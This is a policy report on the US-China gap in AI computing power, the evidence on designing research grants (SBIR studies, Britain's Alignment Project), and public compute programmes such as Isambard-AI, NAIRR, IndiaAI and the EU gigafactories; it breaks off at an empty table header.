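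Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to a November 2026 comparison listed in *AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common measure. On those figures, Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, but Colossus 2 will also grow in that time.

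Chips are China's main constraint. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the research, reports that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's. A Chinese data centre using Huawei's chips would therefore do only 40% as much computing as one using Nvidia's with the same power supply. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's.

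The shortage begins with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones in performance than the difference in hardware would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in compute at about 16 to 1, but the lag in model performance at only six and a half months. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in the market commentary *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's embassy called accusations of distillation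 against one developer entirely unfounded.

The size of the gap therefore depends on the measure:

| Measure | United States | China | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 1.2m H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Compute for training | – | – | about 16 to 1 | ServerNews |
| Largest companies' capital spending, 2026 | $764bn | $102bn | 7.5 to 1 | Heffernan |
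| Power capacity of working data centres | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 | Világgazdaság |
| Scores across dozens of AI tests | – | – | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |
| Users' ratings of the best model, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | Heffernan |

People can cite users' ratings to argue that China has caught up, or compute to argue that it can't. For a government worried about what a rival's models can do, tests of those models matter most. Compute is more useful for judging whether the rival can keep up and how many copies of a model it can run.

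### Telling a real gap from a claimed one

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often overestimate China because they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. Officials can check for each of these mistakes.

Officials should first check whether a project exists and works. One report suggested Horinger might grow to as many as 50 buildings, but satellite images from August 2026 showed three in operation. In September, a local government announced a completion filing for another building. Epoch AI did not count it as working and allowed three more months for server installation. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that East Data, West Computing aimed for 300 exaflops of national capacity in 2025. Officials should check national targets like this one against the capacity that is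 actually operating.

Officials can compare estimates that rest on different evidence. At Horinger, Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove and used that to estimate the site's power supply. Xataka reports that Epoch AI checked the result against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. National totals are much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates, one of about 2.7 million H100 equivalents based on chip supplies and one of about 2.8 million based on the work the chips do.

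The agreement offers limited reassurance because the second estimate, which starts with a minimum of 558,000, assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any time. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The Institute for Progress gives 4.6 million for 2026, according to ServerNews. A government that bases policy on any one of these numbers should check whether the policy would still make sense at the others.

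A state also has to turn its resources into useful capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that power cannot replace missing chips. China trains many AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Looking at how a state uses its resources can also correct an underestimate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* found that Huawei could make up for weak chips by linking five times as many of them into one system, though this uses a lot of energy.

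The best evidence about a model is a test by people who do not profit from the result. Heffernan reports that the American and British governments jointly tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, and found it well behind the latest American models in cyber capabilities. Its place on public leaderboards would not have shown this. Companies have reason to describe a rival as close when they want subsidies or lighter regulation, and to exaggerate their own progress when they want investors. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders played down their chances of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Their caution is more persuasive than a boast, although executives who want more chips also have a reason to complain.

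### Does competition require state backing?

The United States relies on private investment to stay ahead and uses export controls to hold China back. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in an essay quoted by Qian that democracies can slow development only by as much as their lead allows. On this view, a state should help its developers because a lead provides power and time for safety work. People who call for an AI "Manhattan Project" take this argument furthest.

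The race model partly supports it, since a leader with a larger margin takes fewer risks. China is also building quickly. Világgazdaság reports that China has another 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction or announced, and that data centres there typically take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States.

But a reason to stay ahead does not by itself justify subsidising developers. Private money has funded the growth of the American lead in compute. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter citing Epoch AI, puts the American share of the world's new AI computing power at 78% in the first half of 2026, up from roughly 60% in 2022–24. Public support would add more where companies cannot act alone, such as speeding up grid connections.

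Export policy may matter more than either. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Export licensing decisions could therefore change the gap between the United States and China faster than a large research budget could, at almost no cost to taxpayers.

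Spending on the AI race also competes with other government spending. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt argue in *Foreign Affairs* that a great power struggles to afford technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare at the same time. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese translation and commentary, cites their figures for 2024, when the United States spent more on interest payments (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion). Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that governments should take warnings about AI risk seriously without using them as cover for escalating rivalry with Beijing.

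### How each side reads the other

A security dilemma arises when one state's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to another, which responds in a way that leaves both less secure. An article in the Cairo Review argues that this is happening in AI. Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values or safety commitments override national security once frontier AI becomes strategically vital. American analysts conclude from Chinese planning that Beijing has nationalised its companies in all but name. Yet the article finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in their country's military industry.

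If each government acts on its reading of what rivals are doing, support for companies can cause the militarisation it was meant to guard against. The Cairo Review lists evidence of an American breakthrough among the events that could lead Beijing to tighten control of its developers. A Chinese breakthrough could have the same effect in Washington.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that suppliers now need permission to sell to data centres that rent Chinese customers more than the computing power of about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The department said cloud computing had made existing controls easier to get around.

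Beijing responded the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

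Two days later Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that the United States led the world in "superintelligence" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The following day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent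 says* (2026).

These exchanges are good evidence of mistrust and of some willingness to limit it, but weaker evidence that one side's support for its companies causes the other's. Beijing was objecting to export controls, which directly restrict what China can buy, and Chinese work on chips began long before the current restrictions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* dates that work to years before the modern AI boom. Controls have probably given it more urgency and customers, but China would want its own chips anyway.

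A government can still choose measures that are less likely to provoke a response. Better protection for model weights threatens nobody, whereas a secret military programme encourages rivals to start their own. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Cairo Review suggests a narrow agenda for such talks, including incident reports, crisis communication and notice before the release of models with dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. The two states could agree on these while continuing to compete.

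### Building, buying and pooling

Most governments can't win this race and have to decide how much to depend on those that might. Kalash notes that the Gulf states, which have more money than most, are building AI with sovereign wealth capital, which is state money invested for a return. In January 2025 OpenAI named MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi, among the initial investors in its Stargate data-centre venture. Such investments can earn profits and bring data centres to the region, but the Gulf states still need American chips and the licences for them.

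Middle powers have substantial economies but no frontier developer to match the leaders. They can build their own AI systems, buy them, or pool resources with other countries. Building gives a country the most control but costs the most. The $6.4 billion Horinger site has only 7% of the largest site's capacity, and Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund would pay for about a tenth of Horinger. A smaller programme can still support models for local languages or sensitive public data. India is funding a domestic industry through its IndiaAI Mission, and Canada has invested in the developer Cohere.

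Buying gives a country better models sooner, but leaves access under foreign control. The US rule of 16 November also requires licences for advanced chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks buyers there may pass chips to China. Companies in those countries can lose access because of a dispute between two other states. Friendly governments may get better terms. Trump is seeking closer AI cooperation with India, Australia and Japan, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

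China is another source of AI models. Most of its leading developers publish their models' weights, and Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if relations with China break down. But it still needs chips to run the model, and its own experts would have to check the model for security flaws and political bias. It also has no guarantee that the next version will be open.

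Pooling spreads the cost among several countries, as the European Union intends to do with its AI gigafactories. A shared project can afford machines that no member could justify alone, but its members have to agree on where to put them, who gets computing time and what happens when one government wants to leave. These arguments cause delay, which is expensive because the hardware ages quickly.

A middle power can choose different options for different needs. It could buy frontier models from at least two suppliers, keep an open model running on domestic machines as a backup for essential services, and share the cost of research computing with its neighbours. Before relying on the backup, officials should switch a real service to it for a day and see what stops working.

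## Awarding research grants

A grant leaves most decisions about the research to the researchers, but officials still set a topic, call for proposals, rank them, choose the winners, release the money in stages and evaluate the results. Economists have good evidence on several of these steps, nearly all of it from energy, defence and medicine.

Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as people intend, shows how the early steps work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* gave researchers six weeks to send an expression of interest and reviewers one week to assess them. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted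 101 for full applications and funded 60, or about one in 13 of the initial applications.

### Measuring what a grant adds

Grant winners usually do better than rejected applicants, but this may be because reviewers tried to pick the strongest applicants. To estimate additionality, the difference made by the grant itself, economists compare applicants just above the funding cut-off with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups are close to equal in quality, so any later difference between them probably comes from the grant.

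Suppose a programme runs 50 competitions, each with ten applicants and two awards of $150,000. Later, 60 of the 100 winners (60%) and 80 of the 400 losers (20%) obtain a patent, so the grants seem to add 40 percentage points. But among firms near the cut-off, 25 of the 50 that came second and just won a grant (50%) obtain a patent, compared with 15 of the 50 that came third and just missed one (30%). The grant therefore adds 20 points for these firms, half the first estimate, and each extra firm with a patent costs $750,000 rather than $375,000.

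With only fifty firms on each side of the cut-off, these results are consistent, by the usual statistical standard, with a true effect of anywhere from about 1 to 39 points, so a reliable study needs many competitions. It also requires that reviewers finish scoring before anyone decides on awards, that awards follow the scores, and that nobody can manipulate the scores to help a favoured firm win. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, checked this for US Air Force grants, where three evaluators score each proposal independently. They found no suspicious cluster of firms just above the cut-off.

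*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the method to study Energy Department grants to small firms. The grants came from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which requires 11 US agencies to spend a share of their outside research budgets on small companies. A first-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that a grant raised this chance from 10% to 19% and the share of firms with any revenue from 52% to 63%.

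Howell's later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards, and the officials who ranked the firms did not know where the cut-off for awards would fall. A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's patents by about 250%, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. The grant also raised employment by 19% and revenue by 15%.

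The grant could have helped because investors saw it as a sign of quality, or because the money paid for a working prototype. Howell favours the prototype explanation, since the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed and investors could have learned nothing useful from them. Santoleri and colleagues tested the quality-signal explanation in a European Union programme that gave some firms a quality stamp but no money. Those firms did not improve, so a government that has run out of funds is unlikely to help firms much by giving them quality stamps alone.

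*The causal effects of R&D grants* contrasts Howell's positive results for SBIR with a similar study of an Italian programme, which found no effect. The Italian programme required firms to pay part of the cost, whereas SBIR does not, and this may explain some of the difference.

Rejection can also affect applicants' later work. According to *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), scientists who narrowly missed an early grant but stayed in research were later more likely to publish hit papers than narrow winners. Comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off measures the effect of winning a grant over losing one, which may differ from the effect of having the grant programme at all.

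### Open or specified topics

Officials can specify the technology they want or let applicants propose one. From 2018, the US Air Force did both. Its conventional Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) competitions had topics as narrow as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft, while its open competitions let firms propose anything they thought the service might need.

Howell and colleagues studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Winning an open competition had these effects:

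| Later outcome | Increase in probability | Increase relative to the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 11.4 points | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | 12 points | 178% |
| At least one patent | 8.9 points | 79% |
| A highly original patent | 7 points | 194% |

Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though first-stage awards were about $150,000, compared with $50,000 in open competitions. Winning one did make a firm more likely to win further SBIR awards.

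The open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, but this explains only part of the result. Open awards worked better even among firms that had previously applied to the conventional programme, and conventional awards did increase patenting when the topic was loosely worded. Howell explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that an open call lets firms offer technology that officials did not know about.

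A narrow topic makes more sense when the government knows what it needs and no other customer wants it. If an agency needs a way to detect hidden behaviour in a model, an open call could bring in hundreds of good proposals on other subjects. Howell and colleagues also suspect that open calls suit technology with many civilian uses, but much alignment research has no obvious commercial buyer.

Many AI programmes fall between the two, specifying the problem and letting applicants propose the solution. The Alignment Project invites proposals for reducing risks from misaligned AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, lists themes for its AI institutes and invites teams to propose a programme under one of them.

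### Universities or firms

A firm is more likely to turn a result into a product, while a university is more likely to publish it. Private donors cannot always replace public money at universities, because they often want rights over the results. The NBER article describes a study that followed researchers at 22 universities after their federal funding fell. Their chance of founding a high-technology start-up nearly halved, and their chance of being named on a patent doubled. They also published less, especially basic research. This was partly because companies had replaced the government as funders and used contracts to claim the findings.

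For AI safety research, universities and non-profit groups are the better choice when the aim is a method that every developer can use, and firms are better when the aim is a tool that someone has to maintain, such as software for testing models. In either case, the grant agreement should require recipients to publish their findings unless the findings would help an attacker.

Government programmes can also accept company money. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. A developer that helps pay for research on its own products has an interest in the results, so the public body should choose the projects and control the terms of publication.

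### One large award or many small ones

Firms that succeed in the first stage of SBIR can apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. Howell found that the second grant doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents from an average of 20. The first-stage grant, less than a sixth as large, raised them by 250% from an average of 12, a gain of 30. On these averages, first-stage funding produced about ten times as many additional citation-weighted patents per dollar. The second grant had no detectable effect on employment or revenue.

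Too few firms applied for the second stage to compare applicants around the cut-off, so Howell compared all winners with all losers. This comparison would normally overstate a grant's effect, so the weak result is more convincing. She recommended moving money from large later grants to a greater number of small early ones. Small grants also limit the damage when reviewers choose badly, and the rankings in her study suggest that reviewers often cannot tell which firms will succeed.

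Some work needs a large award, either to pay for a laboratory that small teams could not afford or to sustain an institute long enough to train students and keep engineers. A funder can start with small grants and give large ones only to teams whose early results justify the cost.

The exact size and length of a grant seem to matter less than funders suppose. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) surveyed a national sample of American professors about how they would use hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without job security. Researchers were more likely to expand existing projects with larger grants and to try something new with smaller ones. But making a grant 15–30% longer or larger changed the chance that a researcher would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage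 points.

The professors would give up only about $50,000 in funding to extend a grant by a year, while the median real grant is $300,000 over three years. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do.

Applying also takes time. Howell reports that an SBIR application can take one or two employees two months of full-time work. If all 11 firms in an average competition did this, they would spend a combined 22 to 44 months of work competing for about $255,000. A short first stage avoids much of this waste. The Alignment Project used one, and about 700 of its applicants never had to write a full proposal.

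### Paying in stages

Paying in stages lets a government stop funding a project that isn't working. The Energy Department pays the first SBIR grant as a lump sum for about nine months' work and does not monitor the spending. A firm must show progress to apply for the second grant, which arrives in two payments over two years.

The conditions for the next payment can drive away the best recipients. Almost 40% of first-stage winners did not apply for the second stage, and a disproportionate number of those firms had raised venture capital. Under the rules, a firm could not change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors, so many of the strongest firms had reason to leave. AI researchers often have to change their plans when a new model makes an experiment obsolete. Asking them for evidence of what they have learned would be better than holding them to the original plan.

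### Counting benefits to other people

An evaluation that counts only what recipients produce will miss spillovers to other firms. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) estimates these for US Energy Department grants to small firms. Some US states automatically add money to a federal grant, so similar firms receive different amounts depending on their state. According to the National Academies, Myers and Lanahan matched grants to patents by technology, using the text of both, so they could count patents by firms with no visible link to the recipient.

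Myers and Lanahan found that for every patent produced by recipients of US Department of Energy grants, spillovers led other inventors to produce three more. About 60% of these spillovers stayed in the United States. A government that counted only recipients' patents would therefore miss three-quarters of the total, though some of the missed patents would belong to foreign firms. Howell had suspected that spillovers from the department's grants were limited, because the grants did not lead to more citations per patent. Myers and Lanahan's result suggests that citations are a poor measure of spillovers.

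*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traced spillovers from 153,076 grants by the US National Institutes of Health. The agency's expert panels rank proposals within a scientific field. Each of its institutes covers a disease area and funds proposals in order of rank until its money runs out. Because each institute combines rankings from different panels, two fields with equally good proposals can receive different amounts.

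Azoulay and colleagues give an example in which two fields each have five proposals of $2 million near the cancer institute's cut-off. Each field could expect half of its proposals to succeed, for a total of $5 million, but one gets two grants worth $4 million and the other gets three worth $6 million. They used such accidental gains and shortfalls to estimate what extra money achieves. An additional $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every $3.7 million. Half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for, so an evaluation limited to that disease would have missed them.

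*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that public money increased private research across an industry rather than replacing it. A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5–6% more of their own money on research. In an industry with $1 billion of public research and $4 billion of private research, another $100 million from the government would therefore bring in $200–240 million from companies. The paper used data on industries across developed countries and on firms in France. It measured the effect using changes in defence research budgets, which depend heavily on military needs and less on how promising an industry looks.

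### Current grants for AI research

The NSF is a major public funder of academic AI research in the United States. AAU (2026), an association of research universities, puts the NSF's AI spending at $700 million a year, while the agency's own budget table lists totals of $636 million and $655 million. In July 2025 the NSF announced $100 million for five AI institutes and a hub to connect them, bringing the network to 29 institutes, according to NSF AIVO, which is the hub. One of the five, led by Brown University, works on safer AI assistants that adapt better to individual users.

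The White House has twice proposed cutting the agency's total budget by more than half. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the 2026 request kept AI funding at the previous year's level. Congress largely rejected the cuts to other areas. The 2027 request would reduce the budget from about $8.75 billion to $4 billion, according to FABBS's *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), and was still before Congress in mid-October. This time, AAU found substantial cuts even to programmes that support the administration's own priorities.

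AI institutes also face uncertainty when their first awards end. Three of the original seven have reached that point, according to *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026) by Granted, a company that helps applicants find grants. The NSF renewed an institute for optimisation with $20 million through 2031 and another led by MIT, but not the third. Granted also reported that no competition for new institutes was open in September. The NSF has, however, announced $100 million for regional AI hubs that will provide researchers with computing power and data.

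Britain spends less in total but concentrates more on safety. The Alignment Project grew to £27 million with contributions from companies, charities and other governments. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first 60 awards, to projects in eight countries, and a second round to follow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes a separate programme to protect infrastructure and public systems from AI-related risks.

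| Programme | Funding | Awards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF AI institutes, 2025 round | $100m | Five institutes and a hub | NSF AIVO |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | £27m | About 60, up to £1m each | UK AI Security Institute |
| UK systemic AI safety grants | Up to £4m | 20, up to £200,000 each | UK AI Security Institute |

The average Alignment Project award is about £450,000. That can pay for a few researchers for two or three years, so the fund is better suited to academic work on theory or small models than to experiments at the frontier.

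### Applying the evidence to frontier AI

None of the causal studies covers frontier developers. Grants had the strongest effects on young firms that were short of money. Howell also found that each previous SBIR award reduced a new award's effect on patents by 20%. This evidence supports grants to a new company that builds safety tests, but not to a developer with billions of dollars from investors.

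Grants are also far smaller than developers' spending. The Alignment Project's entire £27 million would cover less than half an hour of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. If Moretti and colleagues' result held for that spending, a 10% increase in the federal AI research request, about $280 million, would lead the four companies to spend at least $36 billion more, which is implausible. A grant can't pay to train a developer's next model, but it can pay for ideas, tests and trained people, some of which may influence how the developer trains it.

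Patents are a poor measure of safety research, which often appears as a paper or free software. Patents that build on research can also take years to appear. Only about 20% of the health grants made between 1980 and 1985 produced research that a patent cited within ten years, and an AI funder can't wait that long to find out whether a programme works. *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025) encourages evaluators to ask what gets invented as well as who invents it. For a safety grant, officials could check within a year or two whether developers or government testers have used the method it funded, and whether that method still works on newer models.

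### Signs of a failing programme

A grant programme can be in trouble long before an evaluation shows it. Officials should look for these signs:

- The same companies keep winning but sell little. Schönander (2026) reports that some firms have received SBIR awards for decades without bringing their technology to market. In 2019 about half of the Energy Department's winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Pentagon.
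- Awards lead mainly to more awards, as they did in the Air Force's conventional competitions.
- Agencies want a product, but the firms they funded cannot produce it at scale. Schönander identifies this as SBIR's other main weakness.
- Strong recipients drop out before the next stage. Officials should ask them why and change any rule that drove them away.
- Narrow winners do no better than narrow losers over several rounds.
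- Officials cannot make that comparison because they did not keep the losers' scores. The Air Force accidentally destroyed several years of its records in 2016. The Alignment Project could compare its 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down, though such small groups would reveal only a large effect.
- Funding stops and starts for reasons unrelated to results. Congress let SBIR's legal authority expire on 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). A small firm or university team may lose its staff during such a gap, even if the money later returns.

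## Providing computing power to universities and companies

A research grant buys little computing power. At $2.75 per chip-hour (one AI chip running for one hour), the median American AI grant of $304,000 would pay for about 110,000 chip-hours. That would run about 13 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. Governments therefore provide computing power as well as money.

A team may need a thousand chips for two weeks and almost none for the next three months. If it bought its own, they would mostly sit idle, whereas other teams can use a shared machine in the meantime. Thousands of chips on one fast network can also train a single model, which the same number scattered across campuses could not. Some data is too sensitive for a commercial cloud. The company Prima Mente uses NHS blood tests to study early Alzheimer's disease on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, according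 to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*.

A government can build a public machine, rent capacity from private companies and pass it on, or give researchers vouchers to spend with a cloud provider.

### What a chip-hour costs

Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 and cost £225 million, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). Its 5,448 Nvidia chips could supply 47.7 million chip-hours a year if they ran continuously. If electricity, staff and repairs cost a tenth of the purchase price each year and the machine lasts five years, the total is £337.5 million for 239 million chip-hours, or £1.41 per chip-hour ($1.84 at $1.30 to the pound).

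The cost rises quickly if chips stand idle or the machine becomes obsolete sooner:

| Share of hours in use | Cost per hour used, five-year life | Cost per hour used, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.84 | $2.66 |
| 80% | $2.30 | $3.32 |
| 50% | $3.68 | $5.31 |
| 20% | $9.19 | $13.28 |

India's government mostly rents computing power from cloud companies, which bid to supply chips, and the lowest bid sets the price. For Nvidia's H100, that was around ₹140 an hour (about $1.63 at ₹86 to the dollar), according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government pays up to 40% of the price for eligible users, a minister told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house (2025). An H100 hour costs the state up to about $0.65, and the user pays the rest.

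In July 2026, the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each in cloud credits. India's IT minister put the global market rate at $2.50–3 per chip-hour in early 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. At that rate, £400,000 buys between 173,000 and 208,000 chip-hours. ExCALIBUR (2024), a British supercomputing programme, used an Amazon list price of about $12.50 per chip-hour for its comparison, and at that price £400,000 buys fewer than 42,000. A government should therefore negotiate a discount before it hands out credits.

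Whether building looks sensible can also depend on which rental price is used. ExCALIBUR calculated that renting the equivalent of Isambard-AI's main system at list prices would cost $578 million a year, about twice the price of the whole machine. But large customers rarely pay list price. At a market rate of $2.50–3 per chip-hour, the machine is cheaper than renting only if its chips are busy at least 61–74% of the time.

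The ageing of chips further weakens the case for buying, because a buyer keeps the same chips while rental prices fall. If the rental price started at $2.75 and fell by a quarter each year, renting every one of Isambard-AI's hours for five years would cost about $400 million, compared with $439 million to build and run it on the assumptions above. A public machine can still be worth the extra cost if researchers need secure storage, or if cloud companies have no large blocks of chips to rent.

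The three methods also differ in who pays for idle chips. On a public machine, the state pays. If the government buys only the hours that people use, the cloud company pays. An unspent voucher costs the government nothing. India is now giving up some of its protection against paying for idle chips. Business Standard reports that under the latest bidding round, the government will buy five years of time on 10,000 new chips and allocate it as people apply. At the ₹168 an hour that an official quoted for one AMD chip, this would cost ₹73.6 billion. If people used only 22% of the hours, each hour used would cost ₹764.

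### The main programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mainly coordinates machines that other organisations own. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot would have expired in January 2026, GovExec reports, but the agency is making it permanent. The agency has awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the programme, according to Bruch (2026). The award cannot be spent on new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts NAIRR's combined capacity at about 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 billion billion operations a second. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, it is roughly the capacity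 of 3,800 H100 chips.

Britain provides computing power through supercomputers it owns. Its AI Research Resource began with £250 million for Isambard-AI and a smaller system at Cambridge called Dawn, and the government plans to make it 20 times larger by 2030, according to Salmon (2026) in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. A £36 million upgrade has already turned Dawn into Zenith, which has AMD chips and six times Dawn's performance, according to *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* in National Technology News.

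Small British companies can get up to 20,000 chip-hours after a light review, while larger projects have to compete. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million chip-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, about a sixth of its yearly capacity. Awards ranged from 50,000 to 1.4 million chip-hours, so six projects of the maximum size would have used up the whole offer. Applicants review each other's proposals, but officials assign them proposals from a different pool so that they cannot improve their own chances by marking others down. Officials then sort the applications into three tiers and can draw lots among good ones.

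Companies also have to put in their own money. For a small company doing industrial research, free compute can cover at most 70% of the project's cost, so a company that receives £700,000 of compute must spend £300,000 of its own. For work closer to a product, the limit is 45%, and the company would have to spend about £856,000 to receive the same amount of compute. The government can pause any project if an urgent national need arises.

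The European Union has 19 AI factories, which are public supercomputing centres with support staff for companies, and 13 smaller "antennas". EuroHPC JU (2026), the joint body that runs them, says small companies get this help free. The planned AI gigafactories are much larger. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes up to four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and up to three with at least 100,000.

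Private investors would build and own most of this capacity. The EU and 18 member states would jointly buy time on it, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, so the public role in the gigafactories is closer to renting than to building. The headline investment is €30 billion, or €50,000 per chip for the minimum of 600,000 chips. That price is realistic, since Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip. But Open Future found only about €1 billion of firm EU money. If member states match it, as expected, the combined public money would cover about 7% of the total.

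No gigafactory is operating yet. Tenders for one group of sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the other group to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished budgeting for their share.

The IndiaAI Mission nominally has the most chips, with more than 38,000 now on offer from private suppliers. In March 2024 India's cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion for the mission over five years, including ₹45.7 billion for compute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The government advertises the chips at ₹65 an hour, but that is an average across very different chips, and users paid ₹92 an hour for an H100 in July 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Companies building general-purpose models can have all their compute paid for, according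 to an unnamed source quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

| Programme | Capacity | Public money | Use so far | Who gets time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
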